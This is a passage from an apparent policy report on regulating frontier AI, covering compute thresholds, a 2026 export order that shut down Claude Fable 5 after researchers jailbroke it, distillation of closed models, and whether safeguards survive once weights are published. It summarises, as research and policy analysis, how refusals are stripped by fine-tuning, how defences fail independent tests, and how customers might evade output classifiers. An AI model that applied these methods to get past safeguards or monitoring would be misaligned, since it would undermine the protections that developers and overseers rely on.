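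Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use OpenAI's reasoning models to show how a law triggered by training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, yet the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask why hundreds of small models working together should count as less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

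*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order attached any duty to inference compute. It suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they would put the second model well below the EU's threshold.

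Regulators can partly account for the capability a model gains from inference compute by requiring developers to test models above the training-compute threshold with a large inference budget. Models below the threshold are still not tested. The size of the budget is also hard to set, because an amount of inference that only a company can afford at release may be cheap two years later.

Training may also become harder to define. If models keep learning while people use them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, lawmakers might have to count all the compute spent running them. A popular service could then cross any threshold through use alone, and the total would be a poor measure of its abilities. More broadly, Caputo (2025) worries that progress through ever-larger pre-training runs may be ending and that rules built on it will become less effective. Pre-training still matters, though, because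 reasoning training works better on a stronger base model.

### How many models will cross the thresholds?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training compute grows. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would exceed such thresholds. They expected the total compute available for AI to grow about fourfold a year and assumed that 30–40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided this compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times.

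| Threshold | 2026, median (90% range) | 2028, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by end of year | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by end of year | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

By April 2025, about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. If the forecast is right, the EU's 10^25 threshold will cover more than five times as many models by the end of 2028, although the EU won't regulate models that nobody offers there.

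Kumar and Manning's ranges should probably be wider. They checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true numbers fell within its ranges. But they had also used those years to build the model, so this was not an independent test. Their database includes only notable models, and they did not count modified versions, so the true totals could be higher.

A relative threshold would cover only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. The last row of the table shows that the number of new models covered stays near 15 a year, few enough for a regulator to examine each one closely.

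A relative threshold is worse than a fixed one, though, for controlling the spread of a known ability. If the largest runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold rises at the same rate. The compute needed for a given ability falls at least threefold a year. Next year, a developer could therefore match a model that only just qualifies today with about a twelfth to a fifteenth of the new threshold. The relative threshold would help regulators find new dangers at the largest developers, but it would soon stop covering new models with the same abilities as those it covers today.

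Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk already depends on whether a model's abilities match those of the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler infer that the EU's compute threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the threshold, whereas California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

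### Triggers based on what a model can do

A capability trigger would apply to any model that could do something dangerous, no matter how little compute it took to train. Cohere suggests covering models with scores in the top percentiles on regularly updated tests of capability, safety or risk. Regulators would then not have to guess capability from compute, but someone would first have to test the models.

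Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule could discourage testing. If finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Experts also disagree about how to measure some of the most worrying properties, such as a tendency to deceive, and these may first appear during training, when they are hardest to assess.

Tests before release can miss what a cheaply adapted model can do, because other people fine-tune it afterwards with data and methods that the developer may not have thought of. The developer can fine-tune the model for harmful tasks before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but this shows only how much capability its own fine-tuning could add.

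A law could instead require a new test after each modification. Someone who spent $20 on fine-tuning would then have to pay far more for an evaluation, and people who intend harm would ignore the requirement. Heim and Koessler would retest enhanced versions only periodically, or when they amount to a new model family. That is workable for a developer's own versions, but the developer may never see the versions that others make. A percentile rule could also miss a model that is outstanding at designing toxins and ordinary at everything else.

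### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. Their example of a trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. US law already regulates banks and insurers in a similar way, because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the company can make other parts unsafe.

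This approach covers risks that no single model's compute total would reveal. For example, a company might fail to protect a valuable training method from theft, or use several models together that are more dangerous in combination. The approach also avoids arguments over whether a modified model counts as new. The company would report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, whether they came from pre-training, fine-tuning or a change in how it ran them.

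A company could try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be easy to spot in an industry with so few large developers. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation whose members would be these same developers. Its rules would bind all developers of leading models, who could appeal to a government supervisor and then to federal court.

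A company-based rule is worst at covering small developers with dangerous models. Renting the chips to train the biological model xTrimoPGLM-100B would cost roughly $1.2 million to $1.5 million at October 2026 prices, less than 0.2% of the proposed spending trigger. Someone who fine-tunes an open model for $20 is even further below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this gap. If dangerous abilities spread widely, they expect governments might consider restricting the possession and use of powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They argue that such a world would still need rules for large developers, which is reasonable because the most capable models would pose risks of their own.

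### Designation by a regulator

A regulator can also apply stricter rules to individual models, as the European Commission can for models below the EU's compute threshold. Its criteria include a model's size, its training data and its number of users. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that benchmarks could also bring a distilled model under those rules.

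Designation is the most promising of these triggers for a well-known derived model. If a small company published one that matched the leading models, the Commission could act without first proving how much compute had gone into it. But the Commission has to know that the model exists and have some reason to suspect it. Downloads and independent tests can draw attention to a popular model, but not to a version that somebody fine-tunes for a crime and keeps on a private computer. Even a published version can be hard to find among tens of thousands of harmless modifications. Designation may also come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

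Discretion also makes it hard for developers to predict the outcome. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of leading models based on unspecified criteria. Publishing the criteria and giving developers a right to challenge decisions would reduce this problem. The EU's law offers some protection of this kind by letting developers whose models cross the compute threshold argue that those models pose no systemic risk.

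### Combining the triggers

Most current laws and bills combine several of these ideas. They use compute to determine which models are covered, evaluation to help decide what the developers must do, and a revenue limit to exempt smaller companies.

| Law or bill | What selects the model | Role of evaluation | Who avoids the strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | training compute or designation | developers assess systemic risk and can contest the classification | most people who modify another company's model |
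| California, and New York from January 2027 | training compute | large developers assess risk under frameworks they publish | developers with less revenue |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | training compute | a substantial modification calls for a new risk assessment | developers with less revenue or AI spending |

The EU comes closest to the system that Heim and Koessler describe, because crossing the threshold creates a presumption that evidence can overturn. The US versions rely more on company size. This keeps costs down for start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to danger, and a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could avoid the strictest duties.

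None of these combinations reliably covers people who cheaply adapt someone else's model. But they can require the original developer to test, before publishing the weights, what others could turn the model into. Compute is a useful trigger for this requirement because it identifies the developer while there is still time to test.

The threshold misses capable open models that fall just below it, such as DeepSeek's updated R1. Lawmakers could set a lower threshold for developers that intend to publish their weights and require only this one test from them. The burden would grow quickly as the threshold fell. Kumar and Manning's data for the end of 2023 contain four models above 10^25 FLOP and 19 above 10^24. Nineteen is still manageable, but the number will have grown since, and a lower threshold would need the same regular updating as the present one.

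## Can access to closed models be restricted, and copying by distillation prevented?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw it from everyone within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. It is much worse at telling one customer from another. It can make large-scale copying slower and more expensive, but it probably can't stop someone from collecting the few thousand answers needed to train a small specialised model.

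### What a developer keeps by holding the weights

Developers who publish a model's weights can no longer see how people use them and can't take them back, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA warned in 2024. A developer that keeps the weights can identify its customers, monitor their use, cut them off and supervise any fine-tuning, though each of these takes more work than it might seem.

Identifying customers is the weakest of these measures. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, points out that opening an account takes little more than an email address and a registration form. The customer's IP address also gives a rough location, but a cheap commercial VPN can disguise it. None of this reveals the customer's nationality, and a verified customer can still forward the answers to someone else. For a business customer, the developer also has to find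 out who owns the company.

Monitoring requires software that reads the traffic and staff who investigate what it finds. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of harmful use. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets them to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic also keeps Claude Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. Some customers dislike both measures.

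Withdrawing a model from everyone is technically simple, but withholding it from a chosen group is only as reliable as the checks on who belongs to that group.

A provider that offers supervised fine-tuning can intervene at several points. It can screen the training data, test the altered model, and keep running its classifiers on the model's answers. Training that removes the model's refusals does not change the classifiers, because they are separate from the model. If the provider uses LoRA, each customer's changes sit in a small adapter that the provider can delete without affecting other customers.

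These checks can still fail. Training examples that look harmless individually may change the model's behaviour when combined, and a customer might teach the model to answer in a code that the classifiers can't read. The provider also has to automate most of the testing, because an expert's review would cost far more than a small fine-tuning job.

### The order to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for invited organisations doing defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms already had access to Mythos through the programme, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

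Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, using prompts. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

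Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick granted the first exemption, which allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic could now comply by checking whether a customer was on the list, which is far easier than checking every user's nationality. Fable 5 remained unavailable. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners approved by the government.

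The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique Amazon had reported in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and prompt notice of significant ways around its safeguards.

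### Was the shutdown justified?

According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government's case came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that Amazon's technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. On this account, the government issued the order reluctantly, as a last resort. InfoQ (2026) reports that Sacks also wanted the company to fix the problem and the government to lift the control as soon as possible.

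Anthropic disputed the facts, saying it found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the code that exploited one of them. If this is right, switching off Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, although it says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

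Tech Policy Press mentions a report from the time that gave a different explanation, which was that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

Critics objected to the method as well as the evidence. The R Street Institute complained that the government had imposed no similar control on other models with the same weakness, and was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models. It also warned that foreign governments would now see reliance on US models as a liability. CEPA, a think tank focused on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt people using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

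Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe releases under clear standards and a fair process, so its disagreement with the administration was partly about who should decide and on what evidence. The order showed that access to a closed model can end almost immediately. But it took 14 days to restore Mythos 5 to even a small group of defenders, and 19 days to restore Fable 5.

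### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software and technology as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular customers, but that a letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

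Access to a hosted model is legally difficult to control because users never receive the model itself. Rozenshtein considers three things that the order might have controlled. The weights fit the regulations best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but hardly any customers. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop something already on the control list, such as hacking software. A ban on all use by foreigners is the hardest to justify, because the government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers.

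Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the department explained in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release. Its long-standing view that cloud computing falls outside the regulations supports the same conclusion. The order's stated legal basis was also odd, because it cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality.

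The department could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a customer who asks enough questions can copy much of what the model does. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations don't treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export. This argument is persuasive for ordinary customers, who could copy the model but don't, but less so for a customer who has already collected millions of answers to copy it.

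The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, raises doubt about whether existing law covers remote use at all. That doubt applies to the June order as well as the November rule on renting chips. Legion LegalTech, a US company, sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The case could have settled part of the question. But the company dropped it after the models became available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

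### The dormant control on closed weights

The United States has an export control specifically for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added it to the Commerce Department's control list as ECCN 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it covers the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company would need a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for some trusted destinations and users.

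The earlier rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required no licence for open-weight models and put no new restrictions on using a model through an API. The June order restricted API access, which BIS had deliberately left alone.

As of 12 May 2026, the rule was still legally in effect, but officials had instructions not to enforce it. BIS announced a rescission in May 2025, and Rozenshtein and the *Harvard Law Review* essay both describe the rule as rescinded. However, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Commerce Department had not taken the steps needed to repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury advises companies to keep checking whether their transactions would need a licence, partly because the government has five years to bring a case.

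Even if BIS enforced it, this control would do little to prevent copying. Like the state laws, it would still cover a fine-tuned version of a covered closed model, but probably not a small model distilled from it. It also exempts published weights, so a developer that needs a licence to send its weights to a foreign data centre could publish them worldwide without one. The practical reason for the exemption, according to Reddie, is that nobody can contain weights once they are public.

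### What US developers say Chinese companies did

The most detailed allegation of 2026 concerns Alibaba. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that Anthropic wrote to the Senate banking committee in June and accused the company of distilling Claude. Anthropic said Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with the model. That month, OpenAI suspended API users connected with Alibaba because it suspected distillation. Anthropic had earlier made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

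Less detail is public about the dispute over Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that topped a major coding leaderboard in July. After speculation that Moonshot had trained it using American companies' intellectual property, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese IP theft and raised the possibility of sanctions.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats Bessent's complaint as an argument about trade, and free substitutes for expensive US models as ordinary competition. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Neither reply settles whether Moonshot copied anything. A person can think Moonshot broke another company's terms of service and still oppose a ban on its models.

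Kimi K3's uneven test results, strong in coding and weaker on offensive cyber tasks, also don't settle whether it was distilled. Distillation could produce this pattern, because a student model learns best the skills that its teacher's answers cover, but Moonshot could also have produced it by training the model intensively on programming.

### How much did distillation contribute?

Anthropic's figures measure how much traffic it saw, but not how much that traffic improved Alibaba's models. They also come from a competitor of Alibaba.

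A rough calculation shows what 29 million exchanges could be worth. If each answer had 2,000 tokens, the collection would contain 5.8 × 10^10 tokens. Training a 32-billion-weight model on them once would take

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5.8 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP,

or about 7,800 H100-hours, which would cost $21,000 to $28,000 at October 2026 prices. The collection would have 36 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to make the distilled versions of R1. But it would amount to only about 0.4% of the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier pre-training example.

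The alleged copying could therefore have supplied a very large fine-tuning stage, but it couldn't have replaced pre-training. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, argues that distillation helps foreign developers close the gap with US models at a fraction of the cost. But according to a *New York Times* article she cites, a Chinese company must build a fairly powerful system of its own before it can use the copied answers.

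The best independent evidence comes from small experiments by Yue, Cai and their colleagues, in which models learned from a teacher's solutions to solve problems they had nearly always failed before. These experiments make it plausible that distillation gave real help to developers who already had good base models, but they can't show how much it contributed to the abilities of Kimi K3 or any other leading model.

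Measuring how much the disputed answers helped would require training the same base model with and without them and comparing the results, which only the developer could easily do. Similar wording in two models' answers is weaker evidence, because developers can unknowingly collect AI-generated text from the internet. Extensive distillation could explain how quickly open-weight models have caught up, but so could published research, good engineering and smuggled chips.

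### Account checks, subsidiaries and resellers

The obvious way to counter copying is to refuse service to companies likely to do it, but US developers differ in whom they refuse. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic limits access in China and Hong Kong. OpenAI also restricts access there, but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it thinks it can enforce its rules. Google serves customers in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that prohibit distillation.

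A company can get round a location-based restriction by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely tied to the Chinese military, but that list restricts US military purchasing, and the Atlantic Council says export law did not stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services. Anthropic has reportedly acted against distillation through such subsidiaries.

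The spyware trade suggests how this could develop. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to control spyware exports, but some countries never joined and others enforced the agreement loosely. The Atlantic Council mapped the market from 1992 to 2024 and found that sellers repeatedly set up subsidiaries abroad to avoid export controls. QuaDream, an Israeli company, used a subsidiary to reach European customers after Israel restricted its exports.

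The Atlantic Council therefore recommends checking the whole chain of resellers and business customers, and making each of them disclose who ultimately owns it. It also recommends tracking the executives and owners of restricted companies, so that they can't regain access under a new company name. These checks would make it harder for a large company to hide behind a subsidiary. They would do less about a reseller that buys access honestly and then resells it to people it hasn't checked, because the model's developer sees only the reseller's account. And if only US developers applied the checks, a copier could copy a strong model developed elsewhere.

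### Limits on use and sharing information

Developers can also limit how many questions an account may ask, or look for accounts whose questions seem designed to collect training data. This is difficult because the volume per account can be quite normal for a programmer. The Alibaba figures work out at an average of 1,160 exchanges per account, or about 19 a day if spread evenly over two months. Any limit low enough to hinder copying would also affect many paying customers.

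Copying by distillation is easier to detect across accounts than within one, because thousands of accounts may share payment details or ask questions that follow the same pattern. Information from other developers would also help with detection, since a copier that loses its accounts with one company can open new ones with another. Anthropic now promises to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse and to share its threat reports with officials before publishing them. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. A similar agreement on distillation could help companies recognise the same copier, but they would have to share information about customers who may have done nothing wrong.

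Many ordinary customers also train models on the answers they buy. A shop might use a large model to label 50,000 customer reviews, then train a small, cheap model to label later ones. To the provider, this looks much like distillation by a rival, as does a researcher testing the model on thousands of benchmark questions. A provider can prohibit training competing models in its terms of service, but it usually can't tell from the questions what the customer will do with the answers.

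Some copying doesn't involve an account. The s1 team published the reasoning it collected from Gemini, so anyone can now train on it without sending Google questions. Lino Le Van, a researcher at alphaXiv, told the *New York Times* that it was "basically impossible to stop distillation".

### The House bill and sanctions

Hansen notes that distillation isn't explicitly illegal in the United States. The House bill H.R. 8283, which she calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would punish foreign companies that do it without permission. By her account, the government would identify them, and a committee of officials would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, whose members exporters need a licence to supply. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November 2026.

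A large company on the Entity List can lose its supply of US chips and other technology. It is less certain that the company would also lose access to US models. Hansen says American AI developers would have to block connections linked to a listed company, but that depends on whether answering a prompt is an export, which is still in dispute. Congress could avoid the problem by writing a ban on hosted access into the bill. Hansen accepts that foreign companies could still open new accounts, but argues that passing an imperfect law now is better than waiting for a perfect one.

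Treasury sanctions could go further by cutting a company off from US customers, banks and business partners. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Such threats might deter a company that wants to sell abroad. But none of these penalties would remove the capabilities a student model had already gained through distillation, and people could keep using its weights if the developer had already published them. The US would also need better public evidence than a count of suspicious accounts to persuade other countries to join the sanctions.

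### A large rival and a small specialist

How well these measures work depends heavily on how many answers a copier needs. The table shows how many accounts a copier would need to collect training sets of different sizes, assuming 1,160 exchanges per account, the average in Anthropic's allegation. The DeepSeek row is included only for scale, because those examples came from DeepSeek's own model.

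| Training set | Answers needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| s1's final training set | 1,000 | 1 |
| All the questions the s1 team collected | 59,029 | 51 |
| DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 | about 800,000 | about 690 |
| Anthropic's allegation against Alibaba | nearly 29 million | about 25,000 |

If a provider catches a fraction p of a copier's accounts before they have collected anything useful, the copier needs 1/(1 − p) times as many accounts. If the provider catches 90%, the largest operation in the table needs about 250,000 accounts and the smallest needs ten. The largest has to find payment details for all of its accounts, and using so many makes the pattern easier to notice.

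Account checks and limits on use can slow a large rival, because it needs a steady supply of answers for each new model and governments can punish its business. Even a few months' delay could matter commercially. The same measures are nearly useless against a small group that only needs to collect a thousand good answers once.

Safeguards on a model's answers are a better defence against a small group with harmful aims. The group can't learn to attack computer networks from a teacher model whose safeguards block those answers, and Fable 5 passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to a less capable model. A determined group might still get some answers by finding a way round the safeguards, or it might collect harmless programming lessons and add dangerous material from elsewhere. If a teacher four to eight months behind the leaders is good enough, the group can instead download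 an open model and generate as many answers as it likes on its own machines, where no provider can see the questions.

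## Can safeguards survive once weights are published?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection once its weights are public, because others can cheaply remove the refusals. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data protects for longer, although a well-resourced group can still train it back in. Most of what a developer can do to limit harm therefore has to happen before it publishes the weights.

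### Refusing and not knowing

A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the information, because refusal training mainly changes when the model uses what it learned in pre-training. If someone removes the refusals, the model can answer without learning anything new. A model that was never trained on the relevant text is harder to misuse, because someone has to find the missing information and supply it.

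In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that people had made thousands of versions of open models with the original safeguards removed. According to the syndicated version, The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), *Financial Times* journalists removed the refusals from one of Meta's models in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, so the original must already have been able to produce some kind of answer to them.

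Refusals are also unreliable in unaltered models. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test in which AI models received requests for help preparing terrorist activity. Almost a third of the responses gave meaningful help.

### Removing the knowledge before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a language model from learning about a dangerous subject. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. By the 6ND formula, training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which would cost roughly $44,000 to $56,000 at October 2026 rental prices.

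The filter had to use little enough compute to run on a huge collection of documents. A program searched each one for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pre-training documents contained few enough of these terms to pass, and the stricter filter discarded the rest. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, kept flagged documents that a small text classifier judged harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from about 9% to 5%. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

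The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. It is easy to beat chance on multiple-choice tests of this kind without knowing the subject. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

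The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 training steps (updates to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The best defences added after pre-training had withstood less than a tenth as much training.

The attacks took little training in absolute terms. They ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at H100 prices. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to do 100 training steps could probably do thousands more. They think good training data may be harder to get, since the attack dataset and its test questions together cost more than $200,000 to make.

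If they are right, a hobbyist with a rented chip would lack the data to restore the ability that filtering removed, but a state programme or a team of trained biologists could write its own. The protection would weaken if somebody published a suitable dataset, because anyone could then reuse it, as they can now reuse the s1 team's examples. Nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

### What filtering can't do

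A filtered model can still use information it is given while running. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine could therefore find some of what its training left out. The researchers point out that the user could do the same search without the model, which limits how much help it adds. They also meant the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the test doesn't show how well a filtered model could explain a difficult paper.

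Another defence, circuit breaking, did better here. It trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, and models with this defence mostly failed to use the abstracts. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either alone, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied text. The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but this had no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

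Filtering seems to work well on precise facts that appear in a small fraction of documents. It works less well on general behaviour, such as producing abusive text. Other researchers have found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate. Kawin Ethayarajh, an AI researcher at the University of Chicago, told the *Financial Times* that such models could be too "naive" to recognise malicious use. Filtering is unlikely to prevent fraud or disinformation, which require little rare knowledge. It may also work poorly against cyberattacks, because much of the skill involved comes from ordinary programming.

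It is unclear how far the results apply to leading models. The experimental models were weaker than other open models of their size and handled only text. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that the filter left in.

### Do the claims survive independent tests?

Defences against tampering have often proved weaker than claimed when other researchers tested them. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, whereas outside testers put the best result at several hundred. This is partly because each team chooses its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* provides a common set and applies nine kinds of attack to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. In a separate retest, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*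 (2026) found that several published defences were easy to defeat.

The 10,000-step result deserves similar caution, because it comes from the team that built the filter. The researchers accept that other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did. There is still good reason to expect filtering to last longer than defences added afterwards, because those defences mostly hide knowledge that remains in the weights, and a cleverer attack may uncover it with little effort. An attacker working on a filtered model has to supply whatever knowledge the filter kept out.

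### Harmless fine-tuning can remove safeguards too

Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents without meaning to make them dangerous. To test how this affects safeguards, O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with Wikipedia text instead of the biology material. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models' knowledge of the dangerous subject returned. The filtered models' scores on that subject did not change.

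The experiment used small models and one general dataset, so a hospital or bank can't use it to predict how much its own fine-tuning would weaken a particular product's safeguards. But it shows that a company shouldn't assume its adapted model has kept the original's safeguards. The original developer's safety results may no longer apply, even if nobody did anything wrong.

Current law mostly leaves this gap open, since ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the EU's one-third threshold. A full evaluation of dangerous abilities would be too expensive to require of every fine-tuner, but checking whether the model still refuses harmful requests is much cheaper. If a 32-billion-weight model writes 500 tokens in reply to each of 5,000 test requests, it needs

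2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (2.5 × 10^6) = 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP,

or about seven minutes on one H100 at 40% of full speed. Another model could mark most of the answers.

A reasonable rule would require the original developer to publish a test of this kind and warn how easily fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards. Companies that offer an adapted version to the public would then have to run the test and fix any problems it reveals. This would reduce accidents without treating every fine-tuner as a model developer. It wouldn't stop people from removing safeguards on purpose or detect new dangerous abilities.

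### The decision to publish

Since other people can remove a published model's refusals, its developer needs to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI tested this before publishing gpt-oss and found that its altered version was mostly less capable than o3. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. They also say that there is little shared infrastructure for this work, and that testers need to consider ways of altering a model besides fine-tuning.

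Google told the *Financial Times* that it rigorously evaluates its open models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company doesn't publish models that it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce the risk. Whether these policies work depends on which version of a model the company tests, because evaluators who leave the refusals in place may underestimate what the public will be able to do with it.

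A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it first through a hosted service and publishing the weights later. Until then, the developer can watch for misuse and decide not to publish. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai used its delay before publishing GLM-5.3 to carry out security reviews and alert organisations to weaknesses in their systems.

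Other Chinese companies have recently become more cautious. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. If Tencent and Moonshot suppressed their models' cyber abilities after pre-training, other people may be able to restore them.

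Withholding the weights is the surest of these measures for any one model, but it loses much of its value once another developer publishes a similar model. It also denies the model to people with good uses for it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which leading US developers would get antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank admits that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

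### The case for openness and the case for restriction

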